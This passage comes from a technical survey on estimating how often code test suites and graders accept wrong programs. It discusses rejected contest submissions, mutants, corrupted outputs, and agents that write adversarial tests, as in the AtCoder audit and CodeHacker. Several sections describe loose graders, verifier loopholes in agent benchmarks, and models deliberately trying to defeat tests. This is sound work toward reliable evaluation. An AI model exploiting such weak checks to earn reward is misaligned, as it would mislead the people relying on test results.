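Rows A and B have the same sum as rows C and D, so the rank is 3. Any three of the programs form a basis, and all four choices have the same average similarity. Suppose WrongSelect keeps A, B and C. A suite of tests 1 and 3 catches all three and so scores 100%, but it accepts D. Whichever program the search drops, some pair of tests catches the other three but accepts the dropped one. This matrix is too small to pass TC-Bench's filter on rank, but the same pattern can occur inside a larger one.

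A more basic limitation is that the matrix records only the results of the official tests. Suppose the official tests for the second-largest-number task are [1, 2, 3], [5, 1, 4] and [-1, -1, -2]. Both `sorted(l)[-2]` and the program that starts its two largest values at zero pass the first two tests and fail the third. Their rows are identical, so a basis can contain only one of them. But their bugs are different, so a new test on [3, 3, 1] can catch `sorted(l)[-2]` and miss the other program. If the basis kept `sorted(l)[-2]`, a suite with this test would get full marks while accepting the other program.

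Luo and colleagues saw signs that new tests reveal behaviour missing from the matrix. Some programs that had only given wrong answers on the official tests crashed or ran out of time on the generated ones. To check whether an overloaded server caused these failures, they reduced simultaneous runs from 128 to 88, and the failures stayed about as common. They concluded that some generated tests are stricter than the official ones.

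Rank also doesn't equal the number of distinct mistakes. In the paper's case study, contestants had to report the smallest and largest values in a window that slides along a list of up to a million numbers. WrongSelect reduced 96 wrong programs to eight. One reads its answer before adding the newest number, and another resets its position inside a loop. But at least three reserve too little memory, one for the queue, one for the input list and one for a lookup table. They count as separate patterns because they fail on different tests.

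TC-Bench is therefore good for comparing test generators without counting the same failure hundreds of times. Its 37% is not an estimate of how often tests accept wrong programs in general. A suite with a perfect score could still miss some known mistakes, as well as mistakes that the official tests miss.

### Tests written against the pool

Some projects use rejected submissions to write tests, then score the tests on the same submissions. *AetherCode* is the clearest case. ByteDance and its partners collected more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem. Automatically generated tests missed some incorrect solutions, so the project recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests that would catch the rest. With these added tests, the finished suites scored perfectly on the collected solutions.

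A test suite can reach a TNR of 100% on any finite pool if it includes, for each wrong program, one input on which that program fails. Such a suite might catch nearly all wrong programs outside the pool or only half of them. The expert tests very likely improved the suites, since an input that breaks one program often breaks others with a similar bug, but scores on the pool don't measure by how much.

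The same problem affects smaller improvements. Cai and colleagues have a model write tests, run them on each problem's correct and incorrect submissions, and show the model the errors so that it can revise the tests. They stop when the TPR reaches 95% and the TNR reaches 90%, or after three revisions. They then score the tests on the entire pool of about 11 million submissions that the feedback came from.

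| Tests | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| After three revisions | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The first row is a fair measurement, because the model wrote those tests without seeing how the submissions performed. The tests reach about the same TNR as the largest version of CodeContests+ under the same harness, with far fewer tests. The improvement in the second row may be partly real and partly a fit to the submissions in the pool. The fit is probably looser than in *AetherCode*, because the pool has hundreds of wrong programs per problem, but confirming this would require testing on programs that played no part in the revisions. The same caution applies to the ten-point rise in TNR that Shi and colleagues got from their targeted tests.

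### Holding some submissions back

The remedy is to divide the wrong programs into two sets before writing any tests, use one to build the suite, and leave the other unseen until the suite is final. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) applies this idea to 180 tasks. For each task, it selects the three-test suites that catch the most and the fewest programs in a selection pool, then measures their detection rates on a separate validation pool. The selection pools contain 1,088 wrong programs in total and the validation pools 1,236. All but four of the validation programs are reference solutions with one planted change, so the detection rates may not carry over to mistakes that people or models make.

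Contestants often change one line of a rejected program and resubmit it. If a random split puts the two versions in different parts, a test written for the first will usually catch the second. It is safer to put all of a contestant's submissions for a problem in the same part, and to keep near-identical programs together even if different people wrote them.

To evaluate a particular set of test suites, one should hold back some programs from every problem. One can instead hold back whole problems when evaluating a method of writing tests, provided the method doesn't use those problems' rejected submissions.

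Splitting leaves fewer programs for each purpose. If *AetherCode* had held back 10 of the 20 wrong programs that it guarantees for each problem, a suite that rejected all 10 could still have a false-positive rate of 31% on that problem. But its 456 problems would provide at least 4,560 held-back programs in total, enough for a useful average. If the developers then added tests to catch the held-back programs that the suite accepted, they would need new programs to measure the revised suite. Splitting also does not fix truncation, because both parts contain only programs that the official tests rejected.

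## Sampling wrong programs from models or making them by editing

Rejected submissions exist only for contest problems, and they contain the mistakes people make. To test whether a suite catches a model's mistakes, researchers can sample programs from the model and keep the incorrect ones. If the model makes too few mistakes, or the mistake of interest is rare, they can edit a correct program to make it incorrect.

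### Choices in sampling

The pool should come from the model whose programs the suite will grade, or from a similar one, but not from the model that wrote the tests. Ma and colleagues had models write tests for AtCoder problems, and the models' solutions did substantially better on those tests than on the official ones. A model's misreading of a problem can end up in both its program and its tests.

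The temperature setting controls how random the samples are. At a low temperature, most samples are near-copies of a few likely programs. Raising it gives more varied mistakes but also more crude failures, such as syntax errors, which lower the false-positive rate because every suite rejects them. The size of this effect is unclear. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that a wide range of temperatures made little difference to how many problems the model solved, but that result doesn't show how temperature affects false positives. The safest choice is the temperature used to sample the programs that the suite will check in practice. He and colleagues sampled at 0.7 to evaluate their tests and at 1.0 when they trained a model on them, so the training programs were probably more varied than the evaluation programs.

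The correctness labels must come from outside the suite being measured. He et al. ran programs for AtCoder problems on the official tests and submitted programs for Codeforces problems to the site. Submitting every program would have taken too long, so they submitted 5% of the programs on problems where the three suites they were comparing agreed and 50% where the suites conflicted.

Labelling a larger share of the programs on which suites disagree saves effort but over-represents the disputed cases. Suppose the suites agree on 900 programs and disagree on 100, and one suite is wrong about 2% of the first group and 50% of the second. Its error rate across all 1,000 programs is 6.8%. Labelling 5% of the first group and 50% of the second gives 45 and 50 programs, and the error rate among those 95 is 27%. Weighting each labelled program by the inverse of its sampling rate corrects this, so that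 programs from the first group count 20 times and those from the second count twice. He et al. do not describe such weighting, so their results for model-written programs on Codeforces problems probably exaggerate the gaps between suites.

The last step is to remove duplicates, or at least count them. Comparing program text misses duplicates that differ only in variable names. AlphaCode instead runs programs on extra inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs. These inputs have to be different from the suite's. When each input has only one right output, all accepted programs give identical outputs on the suite's tests, so grouping by those outputs would merge every false positive with the correct programs.

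The choice of tasks also affects the results. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to repository tasks, with a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for each issue. It leaves out issues for which a panel of test-writing systems consistently produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. Rajan cites its result that only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. Because the tasks were deliberately hard, the share would probably be higher on an ordinary mix.

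### AlphaCode's estimate of 4%

The best-known early measurement of this kind dates from 2022. DeepMind sampled programs from a one-billion-parameter model, picked 50 problems the model had "solved", meaning that at least one sample passed every test, and read one passing program for each. It did this for APPS, an older collection of programming problems; HumanEval, a set of short Python functions; and CodeContests, with and without its extra tests.

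| Problems | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The figures in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* are the share of passing programs that were wrong, since the researchers read only programs that had passed. The strict false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, could be thousands of times smaller. If a million samples for a problem included 96 correct programs, and the tests accepted all of those plus 4 wrong ones, 4% of the passing programs would be wrong, but the tests would have accepted only about 0.0004% of the wrong programs.

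The 4% is 2 out of 50 programs, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. For the raw version, the figure is 31 out of 50, with an interval of 47% to 75%, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. It happened partly because the developers added up to 200 tests per problem by mutating existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. The other cause was that they dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. If that output is always "YES", a program that only prints "YES" might pass.

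The 4% applies to the validation problems. The developers did not apply this filter to the training problems, which average 79 generated tests each instead of 190. Anyone who uses the training problems for reinforcement learning should expect a higher rate.

If the time limit is part of the task, 46% of the passing programs were wrong, as the last column shows. He et al. cite this 46% as the share of programs that were correct but too slow, but it includes the 4% that gave wrong answers. The share that was correct but too slow is 42%.

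The rows are hard to compare because the number of samples determines which problems count as solved, and larger budgets add the problems on which a passing program is least likely to be correct. Suppose that on a hard problem, one sample in a million is correct and one in 10,000 is wrong but passes. With 200 samples, there is only a 2% chance that any program passes, so the problem will usually be left out. With a million samples, about 100 wrong programs and one correct one will pass, so the problem will count as solved, but the passing program that a researcher reads will almost certainly be wrong.

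DeepMind's researchers noted that APPS and HumanEval had fewer samples and simpler problems, both of which tend to lower the false positive rate. This strengthens their claim that the final CodeContests tests were better. The table can't be used to rank APPS against HumanEval, though, because much of the gap between 60% and 30% could come from APPS having 50 times as many samples per problem.

Reading programs by hand gives labels that don't depend on any test suite, but a reader can overlook a subtle bug in a long program. This is another reason the 4% could be too low.

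### Model mistakes and human mistakes

Ma and colleagues argue that tests built mainly with models tend to catch the mistakes that models make but miss many that people make. They collected wrong programs written by models and by people, and ran them against tests in the style of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems whose tests come largely from model-written input generators. The tests missed the human-written bugs much more often. The researchers also recorded how each wrong program failed and used principal component analysis to project the records onto two dimensions. The model errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were spread widely.

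The comparison depends on how one finds the model-written bugs. If the available tests are weak, the model programs known to be wrong will mostly be those that are easy to catch, and the miss rate will look too low. Another result from Ma and colleagues suggests that tests do miss many model-written bugs. They took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a site with its own private tests. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed.

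He et al. made a more detailed comparison of the precision and recall (another name for the TPR) of several test suites, including their own HardTests and an older one called TACO. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models on 1,253 problems, and used ten human submissions per problem on 800 Codeforces problems.

Precision depends on the mix of programs, but one can recover the number of false positives for every 100 correct programs in the pool:

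false positives per 100 correct programs = 100 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

If two suites judge the same pool, the ratio of these numbers equals the ratio of the suites' false-positive rates. The table shows the hardest group of problems.

| Who wrote the programs | TACO: precision / recall | HardTests: precision / recall | TACO: false positives per 100 correct | HardTests: false positives per 100 correct |
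|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 17.8% / 90.0% | 55.9% / 95.0% | 415 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 34.1% / 84.5% | 59.7% / 93.9% | 164 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% / 74.8% | 82.4% / 96.4% | 43 | 21 |
| People | 62.2% / 73.8% | 64.2% / 89.4% | 45 | 50 |

Whether HardTests or TACO has the lower false-positive rate depends on the source of the programs. HardTests accepts less than a fifth as many wrong programs as TACO when the smallest model wrote them, but slightly more when people did. Its precision is still higher in the last row, but only because it also accepts many more of the correct programs. By the same calculation, HardTests accepts more of people's wrong programs than TACO at all three easier levels, and about twice as many at the two easiest.

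Slow programs probably explain much of this, because they made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's. In one example from He and colleagues, the task is to add up the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program that loops over every pair, which works on short lists but runs out of time on long ones. When HardTests contained only small inputs that a model wrote directly, its precision on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs for the hardest problems was 8%. Adding larger inputs from generator programs raised it to 48%. The same addition raised precision on people's programs from 43% to 61%.

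The individual numbers are less certain than the pattern. The smallest model's recall is 90%, 95% and 100% across the suites, which suggests it may have written as few as 20 correct programs for these problems. The uneven labelling also affects the model rows but not the human row, because the human submissions came with verdicts.

The best pool of incorrect programs depends on what the test suite is for. A suite that supplies rewards will be used to grade the policy's programs, so a mistake the policy makes constantly matters even if no human contestant makes it. Human submissions are a useful check for mistakes that today's model doesn't make but a later one might.

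### Does adding random tests help?

Ma and colleagues also measured how much adding more tests of the same kind improves a suite. On 270 problems, increasing the number of random inputs from 20 to 50 reduced the false-positive rate, the share of wrong human submissions that the tests accepted, only from 22.2% to 18.9%.

They explain the plateau with Kish's formula, applied to tests instead of programs. Let p be the average probability that one test catches a wrong program, and let ρ be the correlation between tests. The exponent below is the effective number of tests:

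detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

As n grows, the exponent approaches 1/ρ, so the detection rate approaches 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p at 20% and ρ at 0.1, the limit is 89%, so about 11% of wrong programs would pass no matter how many tests one added.

Ma and colleagues call this an approximate upper bound, but real suites can exceed it. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail on 40% of random inputs and the other half fail on 10%. Then p is 25% and ρ is 0.12, so the formula gives a limit of about 91%. Yet 50 independent random inputs would catch 99.7% of these programs. The formula matches the average and spread of the number of failed tests, but these do not determine how often a wrong program passes every test.

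A real plateau must come from programs that pass on almost every input the generator produces, and catching them takes a different kind of input. For example, a program that is slow only when a tree forms one long chain will pass on nearly any number of random trees.

### Planting faults in correct programs

Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A mutant that fails a test is "killed", and one that passes every test "survives". Standard tools make the changes by rule, for instance by replacing one comparison operator with another.

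The program `max(x for x in l if x < max(l))` correctly finds the second-largest distinct number in `l`. The table shows four mutants of it and their results on the original two tests, which expect 2 on [1, 2, 3] and 4 on [5, 1, 4].

| Change | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `<=` | returns the largest number | killed |
| the first `max` becomes `min` | returns the smallest number | killed |
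| the first `x` becomes `abs(x)` | returns 3 instead of -2 on [-1, -2, -3] | survives |
| `<` becomes `!=` | none, because no number exceeds the maximum | survives |

The third mutant is a false positive, and the input it fails on is worth adding to the suite. The fourth is an equivalent mutant, a changed program that behaves exactly like the original. Counting it as wrong would give a false-positive rate of 2 out of 4 instead of the correct 1 out of 3. If a share e of the mutants is equivalent and the true false-positive rate is f, counting the equivalent mutants as wrong gives a measured rate of e + (1 − e)·f. If e is 10% and f is 5%, the measured rate is 14.5%. The error is worst for good suites, because most of the surviving mutants may be equivalent. No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, so someone has to inspect the survivors or search for an input on which they behave differently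 from the original.

Mutants also cover only some kinds of mistakes. Changing a single operator in this program can't make it behave like `sorted(l)[-2]`, because that mistake comes from a different approach to the problem.

Software engineers have studied whether test suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, common mutation rules produced a mutant that was also killed by the tests that exposed the fault. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis et al., 2018) found that larger suites both kill more mutants and catch more faults, but that the correlation between the two was weak among suites of equal size. Suites with the highest mutation scores still caught more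 faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants are therefore a reasonable guide to where a suite needs more tests, but a suite that accepts 5% of mutants may accept a very different share of real mistakes. Both studies used faults written by people, so they don't show how well mutants represent mistakes made by models.

For repository tasks, a simple edit is to leave out part of the reference patch. *Veritas* (2026) tried this on 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark whose hand-written tests are meant to accept any valid implementation, by removing one hunk (a continuous block of changes) at a time and running the tests on what remained. On 36 tasks (34%), at least one shortened patch still passed. Removing a single line instead of a hunk raised the count to 50 tasks (47%).

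These are task-level rates, and they probably overstate the problem. *Veritas* treats every shortened patch as incomplete because it lacks part of the reference patch, but the missing part may be a comment, a redundant safety check or something the issue didn't require. Smaller deletions are more likely to remove only parts like these, so some of the rise from 34% to 47% may come from harmless edits. Identifying those edits would require checking each surviving patch against the issue.

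The kind of edit can also determine whether an audit finds anything. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests two benchmarks in which agents carry out tasks in software and a program checks the final state. The researchers edited successful runs. Leaving out a required step or entering a wrong value produced no confirmed false positives, but making an unwanted extra change exposed one loophole in each benchmark. The researchers caution that they wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where they looked.

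### Corrupting outputs instead of programs

Some tasks require a result, such as a fitted parameter or a reconstructed map, and the grader checks whether it is within some tolerance of a reference. For these tasks, one can corrupt the output directly instead of producing a wrong program. This takes little work, and the size of the error is known exactly.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of this type, in which the grader accepted all 376 valid structured outputs and rejected 750 of 752 invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The researchers had fixed the rules for corrupting outputs and the grader's thresholds after a pilot, and they used none of the audit cases to calibrate the grader. Two of the three wrong acceptances in the whole audit were values that differed from the reference by one unit, which was within the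 allowed tolerance, so they are errors only if that tolerance is too loose.

Rajan applied the same idea to 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. Simple rules turned the reference outputs into 780 corrupted ones without a language model. The rules scaled values, added noise, inserted infinite or missing values, shuffled rows, filled columns with a constant or cut the output short. Rajan then ran each corrupted output through the task's real grader.

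Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted no output that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. Four accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted by more than their stated precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table. It gave full reward when the locations of the optimum, which were part of the answer, had been replaced by "not a number". Five loose graders out of 40 is a task-level rate of 12.5%, with an exact interval of about 4% to 27%. The 780 outputs do not narrow that interval much, because they come from only 40 tasks.

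Rajan repaired four of the five graders so that they rejected every listed corruption and still accepted the reference. The fifth accepts a map of magnetic susceptibility whose values are all 1.34 times too large. Someone who knows the field has to decide how much to tighten it, because standard methods for computing such maps tend to underestimate the values, and the tolerance has to allow for that.

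Models told to defeat the tests had found none of these five weaknesses. Rajan attributes this to attackers looking for shortcuts, whereas corrupted outputs reveal loose tolerances and fields the grader never reads. The grader would reward a map that is off by a third, which an honest attempt could easily produce.

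## Re-running accepted programs on stronger tests

Rejected submissions and planted faults show how often a suite accepts programs already known to be wrong. Another method is to take programs the suite has accepted, run them on a larger or more adversarial suite for the same task, and count the new failures. This estimates the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and each failure comes with an input that the original suite lacked. But some programs that fail the stronger suite are correct, and some that pass it are wrong, so the number of new failures is not the number of incorrect programs.

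### How the raw count goes wrong

The second-largest-number task shows both errors. Adding the test [3, 3, 1] → 1 would catch the incorrect program `sorted(l)[-2]`, but adding the unfair test [7] → `None` would reject the correct program `sorted(set(l))[-2]`. Even with both tests, the suite could still miss a program that fails only on negative numbers.

Let w be the true wrong share of passes, d the share of those wrong programs that the stronger suite catches, and r the share of correct programs that it rejects. Then

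share that newly fails = d·w + r·(1 − w)

The table uses a d of 80% and an r of 2%.

| True wrong share | Wrong and caught | Correct but rejected | Newly failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1.6% | 17.6% |
| 5% | 4% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The raw share is too low in the first row and nearly three times the true share in the last, where about 70% of the newly failing programs are correct. Defects in the new suite account for more of the raw count when the original suite is better.

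Real test suites can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. On 80 contest problems, *UniCode* (2025) reports that tests built from random inputs caught 81.5% of wrong submissions. Adding adversarial and corner-case inputs raised this only to 86.0%, so about one wrong submission in seven still passed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that model-written suites accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions. Of 164 suites written by one 14-billion-parameter model, 115 ran without trouble but contained wrong expected outputs. These suites still caught nearly all wrong programs because they rejected almost every program.

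Both errors can arise from a single test. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) checked its held-out suite with 16 deliberately broken programs, and the suite caught 15. The program it missed sorts the caller's list in place. The suite has a test for this, but the list in that test is already sorted, so the program passes. The specification doesn't require the function to leave its input unchanged, so a working version of the test might have rejected programs that meet the specification.

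### The AtCoder audit

Xie and colleagues applied the method to AtCoder's official tests, using the same 106 problems for which they had re-run rejected submissions. They took the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375.

For each problem, they gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, the statement and one accepted human solution, and asked for up to 50 inputs that would catch any subtly wrong program. The agent could not see the official tests or the programs under audit. It wrote its own wrong solutions for every problem, and for nearly all problems it compared these with the human solution to find inputs where the outputs differed. The median time was about 13 minutes per problem.

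| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Program gives a wrong answer or crashes on the agent's tests but not on the official ones | – | 746 |
| The official tests, when re-run, catch the program by a timeout | 10 | 736 |
| The failure does not recur | 7 | 729 |
| The expected output turns out to be unreliable | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differ only by an allowed rounding error | 15 | 589 |

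The 589 programs that survived are 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 give wrong answers and 44 crash. The last two checks eliminated 140 (19%) of the 729 reproducible failures, so even a careful agent's raw count was substantially too high.

One of the 589 programs looks for a repeated piece of text by filling in a table row by row. It handles the first row in a separate loop that doesn't update the best length found so far, so it prints 0 instead of 1 for the string "aa". Another program reserves too little space for a list of factorials and crashes on the input "3 2 2". Both inputs are tiny, but no official test triggers either bug.

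The 589 wrong programs are spread over 74 of the 106 problems. The task-level rate, meaning the share of problems with at least one wrong accepted program, is therefore 70%. This is about 24 times the share of accepted programs that are wrong in the same data. Copying doesn't explain the count, because grouping programs with near-identical source code still leaves 578 groups.

Xie and colleagues repeated the audit with four other agents. Each of the five agents found between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and together they found 906, or 4.4% of the sample. The first agent had missed 317 of these, so its tests caught at most 65% of the wrong programs in the sample. Its tests also don't replace the official ones, since they missed 1,136 rejected AtCoder submissions that the official tests caught.

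Neither percentage is a rate for AtCoder as a whole. The sample contains 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions for these problems, and it is not random because it takes the first 200. Within the sample, 906 is a lower bound.

### Establishing the expected output

A program that disagrees with the expected output is wrong only if that output is right. For the expected output, Xie and colleagues therefore used the majority answer of eight accepted human solutions per problem, after checking that none was a near copy of another. The agent had seen one of the eight, but that solution couldn't decide the answer alone. Three solutions would have confirmed all 589 findings, and one would have confirmed 92.5% of them.

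Even so, the eight solutions were unreliable on one problem. The agent's tests flagged 123 programs on that problem, but when Xie and colleagues ran 200 accepted programs on the same inputs, most gave the same outputs as the flagged programs. They withdrew all 123 findings. The problem had accounted for 17% of the reproducible failures.

A larger vote does not always help, because most accepted programs could share a mistake that the official tests miss and outvote the correct ones. Xie and colleagues therefore settled disputes with brute-force solutions, which try every possibility. These are too slow for large inputs but simple enough to trust on small ones. On one problem, a solver written independently for the audit agreed with the wrong programs because it was based on the same misreading of the problem statement. Brute force showed that both were wrong.

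Votes among model-written programs have the same weakness. In a second experiment, on 41 newer Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues let such programs vote on 1,795 expected outputs. In 15 cases, a different answer got more votes than the expected output. Brute force confirmed the expected output in 13 of them. The inputs in the other two were too large for brute force, so Xie and colleagues relied on three human solutions that had passed Codeforces' own tests.

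The audit's harness compared outputs exactly, so it treated 0.333333 and 0.333334 as different answers even when the problem allowed a small error. Applying the allowed tolerance removed 15 of the first agent's findings, and another 24 when Xie and colleagues combined all five agents.

After these corrections, newly written solvers recomputed the answers for all the wrong-answer findings in the first agent's list without access to the expected outputs. Their results agreed with every finding. One of the researchers also checked 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none. Based on the 202 chosen at random, the 95% upper limit on the share of mistaken findings is about 1.9%.

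### Failures on illegal inputs

A correct program can fail on an input that breaks the problem's rules, as happened with the invalid inputs in CodeContests. To exclude such inputs, Xie and colleagues had a model write a validator for each problem from the problem statement alone. The model did not see the inputs that had made programs fail, so it could not adjust the rules to fit them. If a validator did not accept every official input and reject an empty one, the audit did not measure that problem's failures.

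These validators removed none of the first agent's 589 findings, but across all five agents they removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, leaving 906. Without the validators, the audit would have counted roughly twice as many wrong programs.

Xie and colleagues ran the validators over the agents' tests and found that only 0.08% to 3.8% of each agent's inputs were illegal. A share this small can have such a large effect because a single illegal input may cause most of the programs for a problem to fail. Some of the 1,094 programs may still have real bugs, since the audit did not search for legal inputs to replace the illegal ones.

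A validator that is too strict discards good evidence, so the audit finds fewer bugs, but one that is too loose is worse here because it lets false findings through. Xie and colleagues tested for looseness with 354 malformed inputs and 62 that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a permutation with a repeated number. The validators rejected all of them. With only 62 inputs of the second kind, the true error rate on such inputs could still be up to about 6%, or more if mistakes cluster by problem.

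Shi and colleagues found both kinds of error in the validators of CodeContests+. One rejected an exponent of zero, which the problem statement allows, so no test could cover the smallest memory block. Another accepted up to about two million friendships in a social network, although the statement limits them to 100,000. A correct program designed for the stated limit could time out on such an input.

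### MBPP and its extra tests

AtCoder's official tests are fairly thorough. Zhang examined MBPP's much weaker tests, about three per task, using the extra tests that the EvalPlus project created for MBPP+.

The first step was a static audit, done before any reinforcement learning. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran each on both the original tests and the extra ones. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. Excluding failures caused by something other than a wrong program lowered this to 13.71%.

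On 313 of the 378 tasks, the extra tests include none of the original tests, so a program can pass the extra tests and fail the original ones. In Zhang's later training runs, this happened with about 1.4% of the programs that passed the extra tests. The official EvalPlus score avoids this problem by requiring programs to pass both sets.

The static audit also missed false positives on many more tasks than the three discussed earlier. Programs written during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks where the audit had found none, although tasks with no false positives in the audit had a median of 14 passing samples.

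The raw rate hardly changed with stronger models. With four samples per task, 15.0% of the passing programs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the extra tests, as did 13.6% of those from MiMo-v2.5-Pro. Stronger models should write fewer wrong programs, so this suggests that many of the failures come from defective tests or unclear tasks, which a better model can't avoid.

### Auditing the labels

Zhang's more detailed audit supports that explanation. It covers the 2,821 programs discussed earlier, which had passed the original tests during training but failed the extra ones. Zhang first planned to check only a sample by hand, but in a blind check of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on properties of the tests rather than on the program. In a second check of 20 programs labelled wrong, the evidence overturned six labels.

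Zhang then replaced sampling with written rules for individual tasks and applied them to the whole set. Each rule had to cite evidence, and a person had to sign it before the analysis software would compute any totals. As the rules grew more complete, the share of programs with a verified bug fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%.

Each new rule could only excuse programs, so the share marked wrong was bound to fall, but not necessarily by this much. The rules excused more than half of the programs that a simple re-run would have marked wrong. The final share could still be too high if some defects remain in the tests, or too low if a rule excuses a real bug.

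The 13.71% from the static audit probably still includes many artefacts, since trying to exclude them removed only about a tenth of the failures. If 47.57% of the raw failures in that audit were real bugs, about 7% of passes would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the programs came from different stages of training and the tasks are weighted differently in the two sets.

Zhang groups the artefacts into four kinds. The table also lists unspecified cases separately.

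| Kind of artefact | Example from MBPP+ |
|---|---|
| Wrong expected output | For the longest run of capital letters, 48 of 102 tests expect wrong answers. |
| Illegal input | A task restricted to integers has three tests with decimal numbers such as 1000000.0. |
| Unstated convention | The task is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter, but the reference solution also checks the letters after the first. |
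| Unspecified case | A task about balanced brackets does not say whether an empty string counts as balanced, but one test requires a particular answer. |
| Resource limit | Correct but slow programs run out of time on large inputs. |

MBPP+ gets its expected outputs by running a reference solution, so a bug in that solution can make them wrong. In the first example, the reference solution overwrites the longest run found so far instead of keeping the larger value. For the string "Aaa", the answer is 1 but the test expects 0, so no correct program can pass. Zhang's rule ignores failures only on the affected tests, so five programs that also fail sound tests keep their "wrong" label.

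An artefact can also account for most, but not all, of a task's failures. In the bracket task, 60 of the 81 programs that failed did so only on the empty string. The other 21 failed at least one other test and stayed in the count.

EvalPlus had repaired many defects before Zhang's study. According to EvalPlus, an update cut MBPP+ from 399 to 378 tasks because some had wrong tests inherited from MBPP. Its developers expected the change to raise scores by about four percentage points. A later update corrected the reference solutions for three more tasks. Zhang used a version released after both updates and still found the problems in the table.

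### Tests aimed at one program

The agents in the AtCoder audit wrote tests without seeing the programs being tested. Shi and colleagues' system, CodeHacker, instead reads one submission at a time and looks for an input that breaks it. Codeforces contestants do the same to each other's programs, which the site calls hacking.

CodeHacker targets submissions that a dataset's tests accept but that are labeled incorrect. It first prepares the tools that will judge its inputs. A model searches for illegal inputs that the problem's validator accepts and legal inputs that it rejects, and revises the validator each time it finds one. The model tests and revises the checker in the same way, using wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that look unusual. Human experts had to help on fewer than 5% of problems.

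The attack then has three stages:

1. A model reads the submission and runs it on small inputs to test its suspicions. It can also run Python to calculate, for example, whether an intermediate value would overflow.
2. It writes a program that generates an input for the suspected weakness. Separate generators produce random or extreme inputs and, for submissions that compare strings by their hashes, pairs of different strings with the same hash.
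3. If the submission survives, the model sees the result and revises the attack.

An attack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, the standard solution handles it correctly, and the submission fails. The model never supplies the expected output, which removes one source of error. The result still depends on the standard solution being right, and the MBPP+ examples show that reference solutions can be wrong.

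In one example, the task is to write a number N as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two distinct primes. The submission always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This works for all values above 30 except 36, 40 and 44, where it repeats a number, and CodeHacker found all three. Random large values of N would miss the bug, but anyone who reads the code can work out which inputs fail.

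The best model in the study, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of the targets. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%, and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning turned off broke 23.8%. Expert competitors inspected 600 of the successful inputs and found all of them legal and effective.

Every target was already labelled wrong, so these success rates estimate d, the share of wrong programs that the method catches. A program that survives an attack may still be wrong. Suppose 10% of a suite's accepted programs are wrong, and the attack breaks 65% of those and no correct ones. Then about 3.6% of the survivors are wrong. The real figure could be higher, because bugs that official tests miss may also be harder for an attacker to find.

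*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent called Arbiter that used such attacks to break two submissions that had received full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One gave a wrong answer. The other solved the main problem correctly but then ran an unnecessary loop whose length is the square of a group's size. With 200,000 identical entries, the loop takes 40 billion steps, far too many to finish within the time limit. Arbiter turned to running time after failing to make this program give a wrong answer.

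Tests written for one program can also catch errors in others. Shi and colleagues re-scored several models with CodeHacker's tests. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. The new tests removed about 2% of DeepSeek's passes and 7% of Qwen's, which fits the earlier finding that passes from weaker models deserve less trust. The new tests also reversed the order of GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but this means little because the two were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

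### Checks before calling a program wrong

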